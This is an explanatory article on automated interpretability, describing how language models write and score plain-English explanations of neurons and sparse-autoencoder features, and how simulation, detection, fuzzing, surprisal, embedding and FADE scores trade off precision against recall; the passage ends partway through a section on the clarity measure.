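# Scoring automated explanations of language-model features: how the criteria trade off

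## What is an automated feature explanation, and how can it be wrong?

Automated interpretability is a branch of AI research in which one language model describes the inner parts of another. The description is usually a short phrase in plain English, such as "references to the 1980s", that states what one small component of a neural network responds to. Another model then tests and scores the phrase. Researchers hope to use this method to find the parts of a network that matter for safety, such as those involved in bias or deception, and they rely on the scores to decide which phrases to believe.

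### Neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before predicting the next token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token at every layer. The model whose activations researchers want to explain is the subject model. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one position in the wide middle list of a layer's feed-forward block, the part of the layer that transforms each token's numbers separately. A neuron fires, or is active, when its value is positive.

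Many neurons are hard to explain because they are polysemantic, meaning that each one fires on several unrelated kinds of text. The standard account is that a model has far more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it encodes each concept as a combination of many neurons, and each neuron helps encode many concepts.

The most common attempt to fix this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the subject model's activations. Its encoder turns the activations at one token into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a fixed direction for that position in the list, then adds the results, and the sum should be close to the original activations. Each position in the list is an SAE feature, which researchers hope stands for one concept, though some SAE features still respond to several unrelated things. The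 same explaining methods work on neurons and SAE features, so "feature" below refers to both.

Nobody could label all of these features by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write and score explanations of neurons in the much older GPT-2, which number 307,200 according to OpenAI's announcement of the work. SAEs typically have 16,384 to 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which also notes that studies with manual inspection usually cover around a hundred. The largest SAEs have far more features, such as the one with 16 million trained on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). At one minute per feature, a person would need about two years of full-time work to label 262,144 features and well over a century to label 16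 million. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having a model write explanations for a million features costs $200 with the paper's setup.

### How the loop works

The procedure has three steps, and most projects follow some version of it.

The first step is to collect activations. Paulo and colleagues ran their subject models over ten million tokens of web text, cut into passages of 256 tokens, and recorded where each SAE feature fired. In one SAE with about 131,000 features, on average 15% of the features in a layer never fired on this sample, which left an explainer no examples of them to work from.

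Next, the explainer, a language model, gets some of the texts on which a feature fired and looks for what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues gave it 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and the activation strength noted after each excerpt. One feature fired in phrases like "will return to", "circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal.

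In the last step, a language model called the scorer tests the explanation by using it alone to predict where the feature fires in other texts. In the oldest version, simulation scoring, the scorer predicts an activation level for every token. In simpler versions, it only classifies texts by whether they activate the feature.

An explanation needs to be tested on texts that were not used to produce it, since it can fit the examples the explainer saw and fail everywhere else (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a careful recent test. The texts for explaining and testing came from separate sets of articles, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. For each feature, the explainer saw up to ten of the strongest activating examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. The test used up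 to 50 activating examples and 50 random inactive ones, plus up to 50 hard negatives, which are texts that resemble what activates a feature but do not activate it. The hard negatives here were texts that activated a similar feature but not the one being tested. Two models from different developers each tested the explanations that the other had written.

Swapping the roles guards against a model scoring its own phrasing too highly. But Kim and colleagues stress that SAE features come without any true explanation to compare against, so language models both write the explanations and grade them. Explanations of the same unit can differ widely. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists three for one unit in GPT-2 small and shows no score for any of them. One user's explanation is questions with words like "didn't" or "isn't", another user's is "not" and negative verbs, and GPT-4-turbo's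 is "phrases or words conveying uncertainty and doubt." The text "perhaps we were wrong" fits only GPT-4-turbo's explanation, while "that isn't a dog" fits only the second user's, because it is neither a question nor an expression of doubt.

### Too broad and too narrow

One way to choose between such explanations is to treat each as a prediction. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) call a feature description a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour. Paulo and colleagues say more specifically that an explanation should work as a binary classifier, separating texts that activate the feature from those that do not.

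An explanation used as a classifier can be wrong in two ways. It can match texts on which the feature doesn't fire, which lowers its precision, the share of matching texts that activate the feature. It can also miss texts on which the feature does fire, which lowers its recall, the share of activating texts that match the explanation.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". "The word stop" is too broad an explanation for this feature, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. The example goes back to the 2023 work on GPT-2, which credits Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the explanations were overly broad.

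An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. A 1,000-token text contains "stop" 60 times: 10 after "don't", 10 after "won't" and 40 elsewhere, as in "bus stop". The feature fires 20 times.

| Explanation | Tokens that match it | Real firings among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 60 | 20 | 1/3 | 1 |
| "stop after don't" | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1/2 |
| "stop after don't or won't" | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

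Recall alone does not separate the broad explanation from the correct one, since both score 1, and precision alone does not separate the narrow explanation from the correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues make the same point with six animal pictures and a neuron that fires on dogs and cats. "Animal" ties with the correct answer, "pet", on recall, while "dog" and "cat" tie with it on precision.

Plain accuracy, the share of all tokens that an explanation sorts correctly, does not solve this problem, because an empty explanation can score higher than an informative one. "The word stop" sorts 960 of the 1,000 tokens correctly, while "this feature never fires" sorts 980 correctly. Real features fire much more rarely than this invented one. Paulo and colleagues put the activating texts for an SAE feature at less than 0.01% of the relevant total, so an empty explanation would be almost perfectly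 accurate.

Recall is also much easier to measure than precision. Whoever runs the loop already has activating texts from the first step and can check how many of them fit the explanation. To measure precision, they need texts that fit the explanation but might not activate the feature, and a random sample contains few of those. If the random texts in a test include neither "bus stop" nor "stop sign", the broad explanation gets a precision of 1. Gao and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because features become more specific and a loose description then fits more texts that don't activate the feature.

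Treating an explanation as a classifier ignores how strongly a feature activates, because the explanation is used only to predict whether the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues accept this limitation because, they argue, an SAE feature is zero nearly everywhere, so knowing when it is active captures most of its variation. This argument is reasonable for sparse features but weaker for neurons, which are active much more of the time.

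Explainers make both kinds of error in practice, and the choice of examples matters a lot. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only the strongest activations writes concise, specific explanations that miss much of the feature's weaker activity. Examples from the whole range of activations give better coverage, but the explanation is sometimes so general that it means little. If the "stop" feature's strongest activations all came after "don't", for example, an explanation based only on those might leave out "won't". An explainer can also identify the right word but omit its context. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, report a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" whose explanation was just "belt".

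An explanation can also fail because the feature itself is hard to describe. Another feature in the same paper fires strongly on "each" but also on many unrelated words, so no short phrase will describe it well. A low score alone does not show whether the problem is the wording or the feature.

### Four questions a score might answer

Precision and recall both concern the texts that make a feature fire. People want more than that from an explanation, and it helps to distinguish four questions.

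1. Does the explanation predict activation? Someone who has the explanation and a new text should be able to foresee where the feature fires.
2. Does it cover all of the activation, including weak firings and any second, unrelated meaning?
3. Does it describe what the feature does to the subject model's output?
4. Can a person use it?

The first two are closely related but distinct. For example, "stop after don't" is perfectly reliable wherever it applies, but it leaves out half of the feature's activity. Most existing scores address one or both, including simulation scoring and two of the measures that Puri and colleagues propose, clarity and purity.

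The third is different because the text that activates a feature need not resemble the feature's effect on the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences, and "fires on full stops" would be true in both cases. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on a seemingly random collection of function words and punctuation marks. An explainer that sees only those texts finds no pattern, but the feature makes words such as "her", "she" and "herself" more likely to come next. A sound explanation of this feature has to describe that effect, so it shouldn't be tested only on how well it predicts which texts activate the feature.

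*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied both kinds of test to the explanations from the GPT-2 project. The first checked whether a neuron fires on all and only the texts that fit its explanation, and the second checked whether the neuron plays the causal role that the explanation suggests. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates on the first test, and the second showed that the neurons played little or none of the suggested causal role.

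Of the four questions, researchers least often test whether an explanation is useful to people. Feldhus and Kopf observe that human evaluation is less common in this field than in neighbouring areas of language research, partly because it is expensive and partly because even people struggle to say what a polysemantic unit does. Answering the other three questions does not settle this one, because a list of four hundred phrases might have perfect precision and recall without helping a reader understand the feature. Paulo and colleagues think shorter explanations are generally more useful, and they concede that current scores do not account for length.

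### From grading to training

Scores affect which explanations are produced as well as how far readers trust them, so adding a second score afterwards may not correct the effects of a lopsided one. A developer can have the explainer write several candidates for each feature and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-k selection), then use the selected explanations to train the next explainer. Paulo and colleagues list feedback for training explainers as one purpose of scoring, along with tuning the rest of the procedure and spotting poor SAEs. This already happens. Puri and colleagues examined explanations from an explainer that its developers had fine-tuned on text optimised for the simulation score.

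Suppose the candidate explanations for the "stop" feature are "the word stop" and "stop after don't". The first ranks higher on a score that depends mostly on recall, and the second ranks higher on one that depends mostly on precision. The mistake is small for one feature, but an explainer trained on the top-ranked explanations for many thousands of features would learn to write explanations that are generally too broad or too narrow. The score used to rank them would be a poor way to detect this bias.

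## How is a simulation score computed, and what does it reward?

The simulation score measures how well a reader who knows nothing about a neuron except its explanation can predict the neuron's activations on new text. OpenAI introduced the score on 9 May 2023, when it published GPT-4's explanations of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and predicted activations from them. OpenAI credits Nick Cammarata with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons and William Saunders with the idea of scoring the explanations by simulation.

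### From excerpts to an explanation

OpenAI first ran GPT-2 XL on a sample of the model's training text and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the sample size as 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens, or 3.84 million tokens, but *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, gives it as 50,000 excerpts. Lee and colleagues report that GPT-4 then saw, for each neuron, the five excerpts with the highest single-token activations.

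The explainer's prompt lists one token per line, followed by a tab and the token's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10, where 10 is the strongest. These prompts are long and hard for people to read. Lee and colleagues counted 2,338 tokens per prompt on average and tried four shorter formats. The best one shows the excerpt as ordinary text and then lists its most strongly activating tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this format raised the average simulation score of randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 and cut the prompt to 959 tokens. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the formats did not differ significantly.

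### From an explanation to predicted activations

The simulator gets the explanation and a text that the explainer was not given. Its prompt begins with a few worked examples from other neurons, each with an explanation and a list of tokens and their activations, one token per line. The new explanation and text follow in the same format, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation.

OpenAI's standard version calculates the predicted activations from the simulator's next-token probabilities instead of having the simulator write out its predictions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a text, even when it is only reading. At each "unknown", the procedure takes the 15 most probable tokens, keeps those that are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The predicted activation is the average of these numbers,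 weighted by their rescaled probabilities. For example, if the rescaled probabilities for "stop" in "please don't stop" are 0.2 for 0, 0.3 for 8 and 0.5 for 10, the predicted activation is 0 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.5 = 7.4.

The simulator can predict the activation on every token in one pass over the prompt, while a slower version uses a separate prompt for each token. Both versions require the simulator's token probabilities. Lee and colleagues could not get these for GPT-4 through OpenAI's public interface, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct instead. Some later projects train a smaller model as the simulator.

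### The correlation

The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations. If *s* is the predicted activation at token *t*, *a* is the real one, and a bar marks an average over all test tokens, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

The sums run over the pooled tokens of all the test excerpts. Averaging per-excerpt correlations would give a different number, and it would fail on any excerpt where the feature stays at zero, because the correlation with a constant is undefined.

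For the same reason, "this feature never fires" gets no credit here, however well it does on plain accuracy.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation. The square of the score is the share of the variance in the real activations that the predictions account for after the best linear rescaling. A score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to 64% of the variance, and 0.3 to 9%.

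Because the score is a correlation, multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every prediction, leaves it unchanged. This is convenient, since the 0 to 10 scale is arbitrary and real activations have no fixed range, but it also hides some errors. Suppose a feature is always either silent or at full strength. A simulator that predicts 0 for silence and 1 for full strength gets a perfect score. So does one that predicts 3 for silence and 10 for full strength, even though it predicts some activation on every token.

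OpenAI also had a more direct test, which replaces a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much GPT-2's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht report that this test was too resource-intensive for routine use and that OpenAI found the correlation a reasonable substitute.

### Which texts go into the test

Random text is a poor test for a feature that rarely fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds only to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles and fires on about 0.01% of tokens. If the firings are spread evenly, a random test set of 1,000 tokens has only about a one in ten chance of containing any, and without one there is nothing for the explanation to predict.

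OpenAI's solution was the top-and-random set, which combines the texts that activate the neuron most strongly with a random sample. Besides how rarely neurons fire, Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for this choice. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, but a short phrase might still describe what it responds to most strongly. Including the top texts tests whether the explaining method can at least find such a phrase.

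The choice of texts limits what a score can mean. OpenAI takes a score of 0.8 or more to mean that, in GPT-4's judgement, an explanation covers most of what a neuron does on the texts that activate it most strongly. It makes no such claim about the neuron's behaviour in general, and it warns that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the sample. The released data also include random samples from several ranges of activation, according to a copy of the project's documentation on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, so other researchers can build different tests for the same neurons.

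### How GPT-2's neurons scored

OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, with an explanation that scored at least 0.8. It acknowledged that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht reported an average top-and-random score of 0.147 for layer 10. An explanation with that score accounts for about 2% of the variation in its neuron's activations. Scores were even lower in later layers, and Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were in early layers.

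The published activations also contain a small error. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function from the original. For GPT-2 small, the median difference in activation was 0.009.

A weak simulator can also lower a score, regardless of the neuron or its explanation. Atkinson and Feucht note that larger simulators did better but that none reached human performance. Lee and colleagues randomly chose neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, had GPT-4 explain them again with OpenAI's original prompt format, and scored the results with their weaker simulator. The average was 0.23. Some drop is expected, because choosing high-scoring neurons favors those that scored high partly by chance, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the weaker simulator. Either way, scores from two different setups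 are not directly comparable.

OpenAI found several ways to raise the scores. Larger explainer models did better, though even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Another method replaced single neurons with directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. GPT-4 explained a direction and simulated its activations. OpenAI then adjusted the direction to match the simulated activations better, holding those activations fixed, and repeated the cycle. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. The gain came largely from finding directions that fit an explanation, so it does not show that GPT-4 had become better at explaining neurons.

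Another of OpenAI's methods addresses overly broad explanations. GPT-4 generates counterexamples to its explanation, the subject model processes them, and GPT-4 revises the explanation based on the resulting activations. For the "stop" feature, GPT-4 might generate "the bus stop" and, when the feature doesn't activate, add that "stop" has to follow "don't" or "won't". OpenAI reports that such revisions raised scores. But this revision would raise the score only if the test set contained phrases such as "the bus stop".

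### One feature, three test sets

The "stop" feature can show how much depends on the test set. The numbers here are illustrative. The feature fires with the same strength each time, and every test set has 1,000 tokens and 20 firings. The simulator follows each explanation perfectly, predicting 10 on every token that matches it and 0 on all others. If *m* tokens match the explanation and the feature fires on *c* of those, the correlation simplifies to

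$$r = \frac{1000c - 20m}{\sqrt{20 \times 980 \times m(1000 - m)}}$$

The three sets differ only in where "stop" appears:

- In set A, ten firings follow "don't" and ten follow "won't", and "stop" appears nowhere else.
- Set B has the same firings plus 40 other uses of "stop", as in "bus stop".
- In set C, the strongest texts happen to contain only "don't stop", so all 20 firings follow "don't". There are no other uses of "stop".

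| Test set | "the word stop" (broad) | "stop after don't" (narrow) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 matches, 20 firings: 1.00 | 10 matches, 10 firings: 0.70 |
| B | 60 matches, 20 firings: 0.57 | 10 matches, 10 firings: 0.70 |
| C | 20 matches, 20 firings: 1.00 | 20 matches, 20 firings: 1.00 |

The narrow explanation in sets A and B scores (10,000 − 200) / √(20 × 980 × 10 × 990) = 9,800 / 13,930 = 0.70. The broad one in set B scores (20,000 − 1,200) / √(20 × 980 × 60 × 940) = 18,800 / 33,248 = 0.57. The score is 1 wherever the matches and the firings are the same 20 tokens.

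For the same feature, the broad explanation scores higher than the narrow one in set A and lower in set B, and the two tie in set C. The correct explanation, "stop after don't or won't", scores 1.00 in all three sets. But it ties with the broad one in set A and with both in set C, so the scores in those sets give no reason to prefer it.

In this example, the narrow explanation overtakes the broad one once the set contains 20 other uses of "stop". A top-and-random set will rarely have so many. If other uses of "stop" make up one token in 10,000, a sample of 500 random tokens contains 0.05 of them on average, and collecting 20 would take 200,000 random tokens. Most top-and-random sets for this feature would therefore resemble set A or set C, which test precision only against random text and recall only among the strongest activations.

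Missed firings can lower the score even less when they are weaker than the rest. Suppose that in set A the activation is 10 after "don't" but only 2 after "won't". "Stop after don't" now scores 0.98, although it still misses half of the firings, because the correlation gives large activations much more weight. The correct explanation scores only 0.83 if the simulator predicts 10 after both words, since half of those predictions are far too high. To score higher, it would need to add that the feature responds only weakly after "won't", and the simulator would need to use that information.

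Missing weak activations matters because the strong ones show only part of what a neuron does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that the highest range of activations was responsible for only a very small share of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations were often very different from those behind the highest ones.

### Is the score biased toward recall?

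EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as "biased toward recall" because a simulator given a broad explanation could mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation. Gao and colleagues make the same criticism and cite a real example, in which an explanation that covered every "stop" got a high score for a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". Set A has the same pattern.

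The correlation itself, however, treats the two kinds of error almost equally. For a rare feature that is either on or off, *r* is close to √(precision × recall), with both measured on the test set. The narrow explanation in set A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, which gives 0.71. The broad explanation in set B has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, which gives 0.58. Swapping precision and recall would not change either figure, and both figures are close to the exact scores.

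The bias toward recall comes mainly from the test set, which contains hardly any text that could lower a broad explanation's precision. EleutherAI still found this bias after replacing simulation with simpler yes-or-no judgements about texts, because random texts make weak counterexamples. The fix is a test set with enough near misses rather than a different formula.

The score favours explanations that cover the strongest activations, whether or not they cover the rest, so "biased toward recall" also overstates how much it rewards recall. In set C, the narrow explanation loses nothing for leaving out "won't", and in set A it loses almost nothing when the strengths are unequal.

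Adding near misses to a simulation test is expensive. Gao and colleagues describe precision as extremely costly to evaluate when GPT-4 is the simulator. EleutherAI found that simulating five examples took about 24,000 prompt tokens, while five yes-or-no judgements took roughly 725. At July 2024 prices for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, simulation cost $4,700 per million features and yes-or-no judgements cost $125.

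To score explanations without running a language model, Gao and colleagues replaced English explanations with sets of short token sequences, some with wildcards. They generated these with an improved version of Neuron to Graph, which takes a text that activates the feature and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then checks which of the remaining tokens it can replace without losing the effect. Searching a large amount of text for these patterns doesn't require a language model, so estimating precision takes little compute. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. The method captures only very simple patterns, so it could not express an explanation such as "sarcastic praise".

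*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) still lists overly broad explanations among the main problems of automatic explanation, and uses hard negatives to refute them. Even the best scores from 2023 do little to rule them out. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports high error rates even among the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own score.

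The bias can also affect comparisons between methods. The post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applied OpenAI's procedure to features from a small model, Pythia-70M, and found that those from sparse coding, the approach behind SAEs, had higher top-and-random scores than all the baselines. This could well reflect a real advantage, but part of the lead could come from the bias if the sparse features are also more specific than the alternatives. Random texts would then be less likely to include near misses that lower the score of a broad explanation. Scores on a set with near misses would show how much of the lead comes from this effect.

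### The case for simulation

Simulation still has some advantages over the simpler scores. A simulator has to predict where in a text the feature fires. Someone who only judges whole texts could not tell a feature that fires on "don't" from one that fires on the "stop" after it. A simulator also has to predict how strong each activation is, which Gao and colleagues concede their own precision and recall figures do not measure.

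Simulation also works for any explanation someone can put into words, without a preset list of concepts or texts labeled by hand for each one. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* presents simulation as a more rigorous test than earlier ones and extends it to neurons in image models, using SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, as the simulator. Explanations from several well-known earlier methods scored poorly on this test.

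There is also some evidence that people agree with the scores. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI found that people prefer higher-scoring explanations. OpenAI checked this partly out of worry that an explanation might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way people could not understand. In Lee and colleagues' study, five of the authors rated explanations without knowing which prompt format had produced each one. For GPT-3.5's explanations, the ratings and the simulation scores agreed on the best, second-best and worst formats and differed only in the order of the other two.

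This agreement suggests that simulation scores catch clearly bad explanations, but it is weaker evidence that they catch overly broad ones. The raters compared each explanation with recorded activations in OpenAI's online viewer. If a person sees twenty examples of "don't stop" and "won't stop", and none about bus stops, nothing shows that the explanation "the word stop" is too broad. The person can then rate it highly for the same reason that it gets a high simulation score.

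## What do clarity, responsiveness, purity, detection and fuzzing measure?

In detection and fuzzing, a language model answers yes or no about each text, which is easier than predicting an activation for every token, as a simulator must. EleutherAI described both methods in July 2024, and Paulo and colleagues later compared them with other scores on a larger set of features. Clarity, responsiveness and purity are part of FADE, which Puri and colleagues published in July 2025. These three measures compare a feature's activations on texts that express the explained concept with its activations on texts that don't. FADE's fourth measure, faithfulness, concerns the feature's effect on the subject model's output.

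### Detection

A detection test needs both texts on which the feature fires and texts on which it doesn't. Paulo and colleagues sort the activating texts by strength, divide them into ten equal groups and draw ten texts from each, so that weak activations count as much as strong ones. They add 100 random texts on which the feature doesn't fire. The scorer reads the explanation with five texts at a time, in shuffled order, and marks each text 1 if it judges that the text has the described property and 0 if not.

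The question leaves some room for interpretation. In one worked example in the scorer's prompt, the explanation is about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The expected answer is yes for a text about tackles and guards but no for one about a defensive end.

The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating texts that the scorer accepts and the share of silent texts that it rejects. With 100 texts of each kind, this equals plain accuracy. EleutherAI's first version had 50 activating texts and 20 others, so a scorer that accepted every text would have been right 71% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would have been (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as for guessing. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, explanations assigned to features at random had a median score of 0.51, while real explanations for an SAE with about 131,000 features had a median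 of 0.74.

For the "stop" feature, the score usually penalizes an explanation that is too narrow more than one that is too broad. Suppose that half of the feature's 100 activating texts contain "don't stop" and half contain "won't stop". Given the explanation "stop after don't", the scorer accepts 50 of them and rejects all the silent texts, for a score of (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. Given "the word stop", it accepts all 100 and rejects every silent text that doesn't contain the word. This explanation would also score 0.75 if half of the silent texts contained "stop", but a random sample will usually contain none that do.

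Paulo and colleagues argue that detection measures both precision and recall because the test includes silent texts. In principle it does, but balanced accuracy doesn't account for how rare the feature is. If a feature fires on one text in 10,000 and an explanation matches all of those texts plus 1% of all others, the explanation's balanced accuracy is 0.995. But in a million texts, it matches 100 on which the feature fires and 9,999 on which it doesn't, so its precision is about 1%. The 100 silent texts in the test would include one of these false matches on average.

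EleutherAI tried to find harder examples of texts on which a feature does not fire by taking them from features with nearly the same decoder direction. It left the results in an appendix because the method did not properly handle texts on which both features fire.

The scorer judges whole texts, so an explanation can get full marks even if it names the right kind of text but the wrong word.

### Fuzzing

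Fuzzing tests whether an explanation fits specific tokens. The scorer again reads an explanation and five texts, but some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether all the marked tokens fit the explanation. The name comes from software testing, where engineers feed a program corrupted input to find its flaws.

EleutherAI draws seven activating texts from each tenth of the activation range. Five have marks around the tokens on which the feature fires, and the other two have marks around randomly chosen tokens on which it doesn't. The number of marks in those two is the average across all the texts. This gives 50 correctly marked texts and 20 incorrectly marked ones, and the score is again balanced accuracy.

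An explanation that identifies the right token but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its explanation mentions verbs that link a subject to additional information. The fuzzing score is 0.9 because the scorer recognises a marked "is" as such a verb, but the detection score is only 0.43 because the scorer can't identify which sentences the description applies to.

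But fuzzing is no better than detection at showing that the explanation "the word stop" is too broad. An incorrectly marked text might have the marks around "please" in "please don't stop", and the broad explanation is enough to reject it. No text in the test has marks around the "stop" in "bus stop", which the broad explanation would wrongly accept.

"Fuzzing" also refers to different tests in different papers. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which proposes writing explanations in a structured pattern language, uses random text for the incorrectly marked examples and copies the pattern of marks from the activating texts. A scorer can reject many of these examples from the topic alone. In EleutherAI's version, the feature fires on every text, so the topic doesn't help and the scorer has to check which tokens are marked.

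Fuzzing may be too difficult for some scorers. EleutherAI inspected the judgements of Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta, and found that its fuzzing judgements matched its detection judgements on most of the activating texts, but that it did badly on the incorrectly marked ones. EleutherAI found this worrying because the wrong tokens were random and should have been easy to spot.

### Surprisal and embedding

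Two other scores avoid asking a question at all. Surprisal scoring measures whether an explanation makes a text easier to predict. A language model calculates the probability of a text *x* after reading the explanation *z*, and again after reading a stock phrase *z₀*, "Various unrelated sentences." The difference is the explanation's information value for that text:

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

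For instance, an explanation about four-digit years should make "in the first quarter of 2013" less surprising and leave most other sentences about as surprising as before. The score is the chance that a random text that activates the feature has a higher information value than a random text that doesn't. This is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

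Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. An embedding model turns the query and each text into lists of numbers. The score is again an AUROC, computed from the similarity between these lists instead of the information value. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and found that one with 7 billion did not give significantly better scores. Scoring a feature on 100 texts takes about 4,000 tokens, compared with 17,000 for detection, so they suggest using embedding to quickly sort bad explanations from good ones.

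Embedding similarity works poorly for features that depend on a single word. One feature fires on "plus" in one sentence about construction costs and another about potato bread. Its explanation mentions logical operators and conjunctions, which a simulator can use to find "plus" in both sentences, giving a simulation score of 0.73. Neither sentence is about conjunctions, so the embedding score is only 0.43.

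### Agreement with simulation

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 explanations of SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, with all five methods. These are the rank correlations:

| | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | – | 0.73 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.73 | – |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

Fuzzing is closest to simulation because both test whether an explanation picks out the right tokens. An SAE feature is zero on most tokens, so much of a simulator's task is predicting where it is nonzero. Embedding and surprisal scores agree more with detection, which concerns whole texts. An earlier EleutherAI study averaged the detection and fuzzing scores and found that this average had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores.

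Some of the disagreement comes from the simulator's mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B was the simulator for the 800 simulation scores. On a subset of 100 features, replacing it with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised all four correlations with simulation by 0.06 to 0.08.

Even fuzzing and simulation can differ widely on a single feature. One explanation, which describes web addresses that contain query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The feature fires on only part of each address. A simulator has to predict which part, while a fuzzing scorer only has to identify whether the marks are on an address.

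A high correlation with simulation isn't evidence that a score catches overly broad explanations, because simulation usually misses those too.

### What FADE assumes

Puri and colleagues base FADE on four assumptions, which they acknowledge will not always hold. The first is that a text either expresses a concept or doesn't. The second is that a concept is rare in ordinary text but common enough for a large dataset to contain some examples. The third is that a feature activates much more strongly on texts that express its concept than on other texts. The fourth, which matters only for faithfulness, is that changing the feature's activation predictably changes how much of the concept appears in the subject model's output.

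FADE evaluates the match between a feature and its explanation, so a polysemantic feature can score well if its explanation is complete. For example, the feature that fires on Socrates and on Los Angeles would satisfy the assumptions if its explanation named both.

The assumption about rarity fails if the dataset lacks the concept altogether. Puri and colleagues split their texts into sentences, which removed line breaks, so their explainer received no examples of what activates features for line breaks. It based its explanations on unrelated sentences instead, and described one such feature as "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". In an SAE with about 65,000 features, a group of these features had low responsiveness because of the dataset.

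### Clarity

Clarity measures whether someone could use the explanation to write texts that activate the feature. EleutherAI tried a simple version in which a model writes ten texts from an explanation and the score is how many activate the feature. For many explanations, none of the texts activated it.

FADE sends GPT-4o mini 15 requests for texts that express the explained concept in varied styles, lengths and contexts. It then runs the subject model on these texts and compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on ordinary sentences. These come from an evaluation set of about 5.4 million sentences taken from the Pile, a public collection of text. Puri and colleagues used existing sentences for the comparison because a model told to avoid a concept may write unnaturally.

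The formula looks at every pair made of one concept text and one ordinary text. If *a_c* is the activation on the concept text and *a_n* the activation on the ordinary one, then

$$\text{clarity} = \left|\, 2 \times \frac{\text{number of pairs with } a_c > a_n}{\text{number of pairs}} - 1 \,\right|$$

Puri and colleagues call this the absolute Gini coefficient. It is the AUROC rescaled so that guessing gives 0 instead of 0.5, with any minus sign dropped.

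For example, suppose the activations are 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 on four concept texts and 0, 0, 1 and 0.5 on four ordinary ones. The activations of 5, 4 and 3 are each higher than all four ordinary ones, and 0.2 is higher than only the two zeros. The concept text therefore has the higher activation in 14 of the 16 pairs, so clarity is 2 × 14/16 − 1 = 0.75. Raising the 5 to 500 would not change the result, because only the order matters.

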